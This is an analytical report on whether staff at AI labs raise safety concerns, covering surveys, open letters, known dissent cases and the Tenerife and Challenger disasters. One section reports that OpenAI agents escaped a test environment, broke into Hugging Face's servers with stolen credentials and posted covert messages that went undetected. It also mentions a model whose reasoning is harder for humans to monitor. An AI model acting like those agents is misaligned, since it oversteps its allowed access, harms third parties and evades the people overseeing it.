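No published survey of AI lab staff appears to have measured silence in this way. The closest attempts come from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), whose founder, Karl Koch, described early results in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. By then, AIWI had spoken to about 170 AI governance researchers and some lab insiders, and was running an anonymous survey of staff at frontier companies.

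Koch reported that 55% of respondents did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something was a serious risk. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none had much confidence that the government would understand or act on a report. One insider expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, much as Milliken's interviewees had.

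These figures suggest obstacles to speaking up but do not measure how often people stay silent. An engineer who has never heard of the policy may still raise all her concerns with her manager. Koch also gave no sample size, and 55% of 20 people would be much weaker evidence than 55% of 500. AIWI sent survey links through its own network and later made a public call for responses, so people who already cared about whistleblowing were probably overrepresented. True awareness might therefore be even lower than the survey suggests.

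AIWI has since developed a new survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The questions cover concerns staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. AIWI plans a report, but had apparently published no results by early December 2026.

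The survey's anonymity makes it hard to verify that respondents work at a lab. Instead of asking for a work email address, AIWI distributes some links selectively, includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for inconsistent responses. It promises to collect no metadata but also describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey, which could put off a cautious employee. Every question is optional, even the one about where the respondent works, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies. The results may therefore reveal common barriers without showing which lab's staff stay silent most often.

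More people have spoken to the press recently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back models even if doing so hurt the company, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

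This is good evidence that serious concerns exist at both companies, but Mills doesn't say how many of the sources were employees or how senior they were. Even if all 25 were employees, they would be less than 0.2% of the roughly 16,000 people who list the two companies as their employer on LinkedIn. Reporters also tend to hear from people with something alarming to say. Most importantly, the article doesn't establish whether the sources had told their managers the same thing, so it doesn't show how many had kept silent at work and how many had objected there, lost the argument and then gone to a reporter.

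Similar worries go back at least to 2024, when the company Gladstone AI wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) says that Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person complained of a lab's lax approach to safety, and another thought their lab could not contain the kind of AI it expected to build soon. The number of experts who worked at labs is not public, and Gladstone chose which comments to quote.

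Jeremie Harris, one of the authors, added a reason for silence other than ordinary fear. Many of these employees expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public. A person can therefore keep quiet about one danger to keep a say in how the next is handled, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody objects to anything. Harris was describing public whistleblowing, though, and the same people may have argued freely with their managers.

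### What collections of cases leave out

AIWI also compiles past disclosures. It selected 30 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. Most of the 30 reached the public through the press. By its count, there were more anonymous disclosures in a single year than named ones in nearly a decade. That could mean more fear, more problems, more employees or more reporters covering AI, so the count is as ambiguous as the record of an internal channel.

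AIWI (2026) found that most named whistleblowers in AI and technology had raised their concerns internally first, and that every case had affected the company. Its collection of cases is unlikely to include someone who objected, got nowhere and gave up, so the finding doesn't show that speaking up always works.

Older cases have the same limitation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowing cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Its findings suggest that whistleblower programmes work better if they pay whistleblowers, protect them and let them report anonymously. But everyone in the sample spoke up, so the cases can't show how many others knew of the same problems and kept quiet, or whether money and protection would have changed their minds.

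### Reading "Pacing the Frontier" as data

The largest public expression of concern by lab staff is Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement published in July. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One version of the statement's website listed 1,171 signatories, and Fortune (2026) soon reported more than 1,200.

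The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on launch day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Unless earlier signatories changed their entries, between 23% and 26% of the later 1,171 entries were anonymous, depending on what the last 37 people chose. The table breaks down the launch-day list. Its final column comes from Andrew Trask's slightly later count, which used employee numbers from LinkedIn and is reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

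| Company | Signatories | Share of all signatories | Anonymous | Rough share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 128 (24%) | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 58 (18%) | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 67 (35%) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | 11 (18%) | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | 3 (17%) | No estimate |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the statement, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are the most willing to speak up, because company leaders signed it too. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer and Meta's chief scientist. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement.

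An employee who signs the same statement as her chief executive is not opposing him, so her chance of a penalty in the speaking-up inequality is close to zero. She might even worry about how it would look if she didn't sign. The statement's request is also addressed to the government, and no lab is asked to delay anything. Someone could sign it and still say nothing about a dangerous test result.

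Signing doesn't show that someone has a safety objection. One signatory from Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous but that the option to slow down was important. Another, from Google, wrote "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. This is much closer to criticism of an employer, but a simple count includes both in the same way. People who never signed may have disagreed with the statement or never seen it. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026). The organisers' contacts may have affected which companies and teams heard about it first.

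The anonymous signatures are more informative, because these people agreed with the statement but did not want their names on it. About a quarter of Anthropic's signatories hid their names even though their chief executive had given his. The list does not include anyone's reasons, and they may have feared online abuse, visa trouble or a future employer's reaction rather than their current managers. Google's higher rate is unlikely to be due to chance, given the numbers involved. The lack of an official endorsement from Google might explain it, but Stan does not list Meta as endorsing the statement either, and Meta's rate was much lower, though it had only 62 signatories.

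Letters criticising the signatories' own employers are a better test of willingness to oppose management. In December 2025, Paoli reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company's AI* (2025) that staff had warned that Amazon's approach would damage democracy, jobs and the planet. In February 2026, more than 160 people from Google signed a letter urging the leaders of Google and OpenAI to resist Pentagon demands over military AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The organisers verified signatures but let people remain anonymous. Still, both letters concern company policy, and signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone to a launch that one's manager wants.

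A lab could measure the effect of its executives' views more directly by showing all staff the same hypothetical safety statement and asking whether they would sign it. It would tell a random half to imagine that the chief executive supports the statement and the other half that the chief executive opposes it. If 60% would sign with the chief executive's support and 35% would sign despite opposition, then opposition rather than support would lower willingness to sign by 25 percentage points. People may misjudge what they would really do, but the comparison would separate the chief executive's influence from staff's own views of the statement.

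### What nobody has measured

No public source gives the share of lab staff who had a serious safety concern in a given period and told nobody who could act on it. Without that figure, nobody can say whether silence is more common at OpenAI than at Anthropic, among junior staff than senior staff, or now than in 2024. There is also no public estimate of how often an objection changes a launch, or how often the person who raised it suffers for it.

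Labs may hold some of these figures from their own staff surveys. But at the time of the 2025 interview, Koch knew of no frontier lab that told even its own employees how many reports its internal channel had received, how many remained open, or whether people who made reports had suffered retaliation.

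## Reading the known cases of dissent at AI labs

Labs don't publish figures on how often staff keep safety concerns to themselves, so outsiders judge how labs treat dissent mainly from the cases that became public. A case can show in detail how an objection failed, or what happened to the person who made it. But the person and the company often give different accounts, and objections that managers accept rarely make the news.

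### Seven questions for each case

1. What rank did the person hold? A team leader usually has more influence than a junior engineer, and can more easily find another job.
2. What did they object to? A manager can answer an objection to one launch by waiting, but can't do much about an objection to the whole industry.
3. Whom did they tell first? If they went straight to the public, the case reveals little about how well internal channels work.
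4. How did management answer? A manager who argues back has at least heard the objection.
5. What did it cost them? Losses that people choose, such as resigning, differ from penalties that a company imposes.
6. What changed? The decision they objected to matters more here than publicity.
7. Which facts are in dispute, and what evidence would settle them?

### Earlier cases at Google and OpenAI

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with several co-authors about the risks of large language models. Her manager had approved it, according to AIWI, but executives blocked its publication. Gebru protested and was out of the company by December. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Her manager's support did not protect her once executives disagreed. AIWI links her case to an open letter with 7,000 signatures, an inquiry from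 Congress and changes to Google's AI ethics work.

At OpenAI in November 2023, the objection came from the board, which removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove him, also signed. Altman returned within five days of his removal. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) describes safety as a point of contention among the directors. But the board did not publicly name a dangerous model or launch, so it is unclear how far safety motivated the removal.

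The staff letter was a very effective use of voice, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's staff could safely oppose their chief executive, since they were supporting him. When more than nine in ten colleagues sign a letter, those who don't sign also become conspicuous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, did not sign. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not demand an independent replacement.

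OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking, as in The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). He considered such exchanges normal at OpenAI, and thezvi writes that several dozen former colleagues agreed. Aschenbrenner had also written a memo criticising the company's security. He says OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him. If so, the company penalised him for objecting, but the public evidence for this is mostly his own account.

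Jan Leike ranked much higher, as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He resigned in May 2024 with the complaint about computing power described earlier. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time", so they knew his view, and he left because he had failed to persuade them. He soon joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks left in the few months up to August (Fortune, 2024). Each departure removed someone who might have objected to a later launch.

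### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training a model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly".

Coxon's reasons differed for each company. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they kept racing because they believed no competitor would be as careful. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he considered both companies' safety work inadequate under so much competitive pressure, but did not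 call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful systems.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that the race would eventually force it to do so. Postponing one launch could not have satisfied him. Axios called him a whistleblower in the headline of *Scoop* (2026), although he did not reveal any specific misconduct. The public accounts don't establish whether he raised his concerns with anyone at Anthropic before leaving. His case is therefore weak evidence about whether managers there listen to objections.

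Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is evidence that he meant what he wrote. He had been there for four months, and staff must stay for six before any of their shares vest, so he left with none. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to make Anthropic's products sound powerful and raise the company's value. He did keep shares in OpenAI.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems and that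 "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Neither man is known to have been penalized, though their comments were awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. But both men lead teams, and the company's own leaders talk about the danger they described. Their experience therefore doesn't show that a junior engineer could safely oppose a launch her vice-president wants. Marks's remark, if accurate, also suggests that a lab can keep going even when its senior managers are very worried, so taking a concern to someone senior may not be enough to stop anything.

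Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits the resignation with getting three senators to back the same legislation, though they had been far apart on AI. The speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

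The effect inside the labs is harder to trace. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. But the company was also under pressure because its AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. It might have made the same promise if Coxon had stayed.

### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

In his essay in The Atlantic in early October, David Robinson, the former transparency lead, argued that OpenAI had succeeded through trial and error, and that this approach was becoming too dangerous as its models grew more capable. He cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) places him among a growing number of employees raising the alarm.

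Robinson wanted labs to copy nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and have layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices. If he is right, hiring more careful people would not be enough, because launches would still come too fast for them to take proper care.

OpenAI did not publicly attack him. Constantin reported that a spokesperson listed improvements under way, including tighter security in its testing systems, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. These address part of his complaint, but not his wish for a slower pace. As with Coxon, it is not publicly known whom he told before he resigned, or what they replied.

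### The warning before the Hugging Face breach

Robinson was probably referring to an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Members of Congress wrote in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) that OpenAI did not detect the incident for several days.

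There may have been earlier signs of trouble. A letter from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) quotes an OpenAI staff member who told Time that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The senator also asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks.

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from an October letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times.

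Of all the known cases, this one most resembles the evaluation engineer's. The two employees objected to a specific practice while there was still time to change it, and they told people who could have changed it. Better internal channels would not have helped, because the objection had already reached the executives, who, by this account, gave the launch schedule as their reason for carrying on.

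Their concern appears to have been well founded. In late October, OpenAI reported that when it replayed the breach with its new monitors, they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. However, OpenAI built those monitors after the breach, so the replay may overstate what better monitoring would have caught at the time. The employees' exact words are not public, nor is what later happened to the employees. OpenAI's reply to earlier questions from Congress did not mention the warnings. It cited a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports and assessments by outside researchers, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar.

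### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The first reports, including *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), described an allegation that the three had passed confidential information to an outside safety group.

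A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had never dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, and that the company was working out its policies for the investigation as it went along. They also wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier.

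The three described different circumstances:

- Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. Nobody gave him details or put anything in writing.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning visible to the people who monitor them. He says he coordinated this with board members and top executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. In his exit call, OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations.
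- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. It didn't, and the executive's messages appeared among her own. She says she clicked on a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI responded the next day that it had parted ways with them after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*,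 2026). It also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini but did not say what the violations were (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

| Point | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Balesni: they put safety before the company's short-term interests | Repeated mishandling of sensitive information |
| The rules | Still developing, and unclear to staff | Clear |
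| Contact with METR | Part of Korbak's job, and the reason OpenAI gave him | Not the whole of the problem |
| Confidential information | They never gave any to outsiders | They mishandled it, in ways OpenAI has not specified |
| Effect on colleagues | Staff are now afraid | OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns |

OpenAI has weakened its own position on whether the rules were clear. It gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including one to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak and Balesni say they lost their jobs over collaboration, so the memo is relevant to their case even if the company's rules about secrets were clear.

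### What has emerged since

Later in October, The Wall Street Journal reported more about the investigation, in an article that Free Press Journal summarises. The investigation reportedly began after a September article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning harder for humans to see. OpenAI treated the September article as a possible leak and suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, a private messaging app. The team found that some chats were set to delete messages automatically.

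The researchers deny being the source of the article. They point out that the article damaged their efforts to get several companies to limit such designs. They had also argued inside OpenAI for keeping the workings of its models visible, so they had raised a safety objection of their own before the investigation started.

The deleted messages fit either account. Somebody leaking secrets would want them to disappear, but many people set messages to delete automatically for ordinary privacy. If nobody kept a copy, there may never be proof of what the messages contained. OpenAI also had reason to worry about security, since the authorities had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging one of its meeting rooms.

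Both sides could be telling much of the truth. OpenAI could have looked for a leaker, starting with the people who talked most to outsiders, and found breaches of its rules but not the source of the article. In that case, it could honestly say that it dismissed the three for mishandling information, and they could honestly say that they were not the leakers and came under suspicion because of their safety work. Nothing public so far proves that this happened, but it would explain why the three heard such different reasons.

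In the letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published answers by early December.

One of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, has not come true so far. In November, OpenAI chose METR for the embedded assessments described earlier. This supports OpenAI's claim that it still wants outside scrutiny, but does little to explain why it dismissed the three.

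The most useful missing evidence is how OpenAI treated other people who did similar things. Its explanation becomes more likely if it has also dismissed staff who committed similar breaches but had never raised a safety concern, and the researchers' explanation becomes more likely if it usually lets such breaches pass. An assessor with access to the company should ask for those records, the written policies in force that September, and the findings about each person. Until someone sees this evidence, it is reasonable to say that OpenAI dismissed three people who had raised safety concerns, but not that it dismissed them for raising those concerns.

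### Whether people try internal routes first

Dissenters seem to raise their concerns inside the company first in most of the cases where the facts are known. Leike argued with OpenAI's leaders, the two unnamed employees went to executives, and Balesni says he kept his managers informed. AIWI found the same pattern in all six named cases in its comparison, which also covers the 16 anonymous AI safety cases mentioned earlier. One of the six, Jack Poulson, spent about a month asking for explanations within Google about a censored search engine for China before he resigned.

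In the anonymous cases, AIWI concludes that internal channels did not exist for the concern, were inadequate, or were part of the complaint. If so, those employees had little reason to use internal channels. But AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. It also chose its 22 cases from more than 70, and only one of the six named people, Kokotajlo, worked at a company founded to build AI. The others came from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Tesla. Whistleblowers also have a reason to emphasise that they tried internal routes, because having done so makes them look more reasonable.

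When a concern about a lab reaches the press, somebody inside the lab has probably heard it already. The lab should find out who heard it and what they did about it before looking for the source of the leak.

### Whether seniority protects people

Rank appears to protect dissenters, but not reliably. Hubinger and Marks lead teams and have suffered no known penalty. Leike left voluntarily and quickly found a similar job. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni, who had less authority. But Gebru co-led a team and still lost her job, and three OpenAI directors lost their seats after trying to remove a chief executive who formally answered to them.

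What people objected to may matter more than their rank. Hubinger and Marks spoke about a general danger, without asking Anthropic to cancel anything. Gebru challenged a decision by executives, and the directors challenged Altman himself. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had argued against a direction its models were taking. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations, especially since senior people may choose more carefully what to criticise.

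Support from superiors also seems to offer limited protection. Gebru had her manager's approval, and Balesni believed that senior people at OpenAI backed his work. Neither had a guarantee that this support would hold if someone more powerful objected. Staff who rely on a manager's informal permission would be safer if they had it in writing.

The personal consequences of speaking up also vary widely. Among AIWI's six, three founded organisations that now work to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company he criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but was still unemployed when AIWI described his case. Lab staff will hear about outcomes like his, and his legal wins may not reassure them much.

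### How unclear rules silence people

The dismissals could discourage OpenAI's staff from speaking up even if the company had good reasons for them. Employees judge the chance of a penalty from what they can see. They know that three colleagues who worked on safety and talked to outsiders lost their jobs, but they can't see the evidence against those colleagues.

In the earlier fear example, the evaluation engineer speaks up only if she puts the chance of a penalty below 18%. If the dismissals raise her estimate from 5% to 20%, she stays silent, whether the dismissed employees leaked secrets or did nothing wrong.

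A precise rule could lower an employee's estimate of her risk of being punished without making the company more lenient. OpenAI could, for instance, tell staff that they may discuss test results with the evaluators it has hired but may not describe the design of its models. She could then discuss a test result with those evaluators with little fear, even if the company dismissed everyone who described a design. Without such a rule, she has to avoid anything that somebody might later call a breach, which covers much more than the company needs to keep secret.

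Vague rules also hurt a company acting in good faith, because it can't show that it treated a critic like anyone else. Wang told her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI denied this, but it had given staff few facts to judge by.

No one knows how many people the dismissals have silenced. The claim that staff are afraid comes from the three researchers, who had just lost their jobs and wanted the company to change course. The claim is plausible, because Morrison and Milliken's theory predicts that such stories spread and shape what everyone expects. But only a survey like the one described earlier could show whether more of OpenAI's staff now hold back concerns.

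### Objections that never become public

Staff sometimes resign or call a reporter after a manager rejects their objection, but they have no reason to if the manager accepts it and postpones a launch. The public record therefore contains a far higher proportion of rejected objections than a lab's own files would.

The invented figures below compare two labs whose staff each raise 100 serious objections. The first lab accepts 80 and the second accepts 20. In both labs, 1% of accepted objections become public. At the first lab, 20% of rejected objections become public. At the second, only 5% do, because staff are more afraid of going public.

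| | Lab that usually listens | Lab that usually doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Objections accepted | 80 | 20 |
| Objections rejected | 20 | 80 |
| Accepted objections that become public | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rejected objections that become public | 4 | 4 |
| Total public cases | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Share of public cases that are rejections | 83% | 95% |

The two labs look much the same from outside, each with four or five public cases, nearly all of them bad, although one lab rejects four times as many objections as the other. The lab that rejects fewer even has slightly more public cases. Counting scandals is therefore a poor way to rank labs, and OpenAI's prominence among the cases here doesn't prove that it treats dissent worse than its competitors. The same weakness applies to the counts from AIWI's 16 anonymous cases, of which OpenAI accounts for six and xAI for five.

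Documented examples of objections that succeeded inside a lab are rare. The clearest is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and even there it is uncertain how much the researchers' objections mattered. Fortune (2024) also reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. The safety researchers presumably won some of these arguments, but there is no public list of the outcomes.

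The dismissed researchers wrote that until their dismissal, OpenAI's staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They had just lost their jobs, so they had little reason to flatter the company, although they were also trying to persuade it to keep that culture. Their account suggests that many objections never became known cases because staff could debate them at work.

A lab could correct some of this imbalance by publishing a short, anonymous account of every serious objection in a year, including the ones it accepted. Until then, the known cases are useful for finding ways in which a lab can fail, but no number of them can establish how often each failure happens. The well-documented case of the two employees who warned about monitoring is enough to show that executives can hear an objection and still put the launch date first.

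### The questions applied

| Who | Objected to | Told first | Management's answer | Cost | What changed | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, team co-lead, Google (2020) | Executives blocking her paper | Managers at Google | Kept the block | Her job | Google reorganised its AI ethics work | Whether she resigned |
| Directors of OpenAI (2023) | Altman's lack of candour | The board itself | Altman returned with staff support | Most lost their seats | OpenAI got a new board | How much safety mattered |
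| Aschenbrenner, researcher, OpenAI (2024) | Weak security | People inside OpenAI | Fired him over an alleged leak | His job | Nothing known | Whether his memo was the reason |
| Leike, head of alignment, OpenAI (2024) | The company's priorities | OpenAI's leaders | Did not change course enough for him | His job, by choice | OpenAI dissolved his team | What each side proposed |
| Two unnamed employees, OpenAI (2026) | Poor monitoring during tests | Executives | Tests had to move fast | Unknown | New monitors, after the breach | Their exact warning |
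| Coxon, researcher, Anthropic (2026) | The race to superintelligence | Unknown | No immediate comment | His job and unvested shares, by choice | Lawmakers took up the issue | Whether he objected internally |
| Hubinger and Marks, team leaders, Anthropic (2026) | The lack of a reliable way to align AI | Unknown | No known penalty | None known | Nothing specific | Whether junior staff could do the same |
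| Robinson, transparency lead, OpenAI (2026) | Trial and error at high speed | Unknown | Listed safety improvements | His job, by choice | Nothing specific | Whether he objected internally |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety staff, OpenAI (2026) | Models becoming harder to monitor | Colleagues and senior staff | Dismissed them, citing information rules | Their jobs | OpenAI repeated its promise on outside evaluators | Why OpenAI dismissed them |

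## Running decisions so that junior staff object

Many details of the known cases at AI labs are still not public. Investigators of aviation and space accidents can recover recordings, emails and sworn testimony, so they can often establish who warned whom and where the warning stopped. Airlines, hospitals and regulators have since changed how they make decisions, and researchers have tested some of those changes.

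### Tenerife, 1977

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in low cloud at Tenerife in the Canary Islands, killing 583 people. A plane from the Dutch airline KLM had started its take-off while a Pan Am plane was still taxiing on the same runway. The KLM captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, was also the airline's chief flying instructor, according to a summary of the Ministerio de Fomento's *Final Report Collision between B747 KLM and B747 PAN AM Los Rodeos* (1978).

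The KLM captain's first officer, Klaas Meurs, corrected him once. According to the cockpit transcript adapted in NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, the captain began to open the throttles, and Meurs pointed out that they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain told him to ask for it. The controller then cleared their route but not their take-off, and the captain set off anyway. The controller told the KLM crew to stand by just as the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two calls interfered, and the KLM crew heard little more than "OK" and a squeal, according to the Museum of Flight's *The World's Worst Aircraft Disaster*.

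The flight engineer, Willem Schreuder, then heard the tower ask Pan Am to report when it was clear. He asked whether Pan Am was still on the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it had left, and the take-off continued. The Spanish report, *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), identified four errors by the captain, including this answer, as the fundamental cause. It also mentioned the radio interference, imprecise wording and the captain's worry about exceeding Dutch limits on working hours.

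Schreuder raised the information that could have prevented the crash, but he put it as a question, so the captain could end the matter by answering. The captain's standing and the speed of the exchange suggest that rank kept the crew from pressing harder, though the official conclusions do not state this. The crew were not simply too frightened to speak, since Meurs had contradicted the captain a minute or so earlier.

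### Challenger, 1986

Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and hot gas had damaged some of these rings on earlier flights. In a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that without urgent work the company risked "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities".

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted below-freezing temperatures for the space shuttle Challenger's launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers thought the cold would make the O-rings too stiff to seal in time. That evening, their vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, advised NASA on a conference call not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against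 it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the reasoning. When Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern, he couldn't. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from most of the people on the call.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, with sketches and photographs, until they realised nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, then asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers decided to recommend the launch. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of it, and nobody polled them. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

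Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night its staff were trying to prove it wasn't. They failed because the evidence was inconclusive. The same evidence would have failed to prove that the launch was safe, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

The objection then stopped two levels below the top. Mulloy's manager, Stanley Reinartz, chose not to pass it on. At about 11.30 that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings, because he considered the matter settled at his own level. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they never heard of Thiokol's objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

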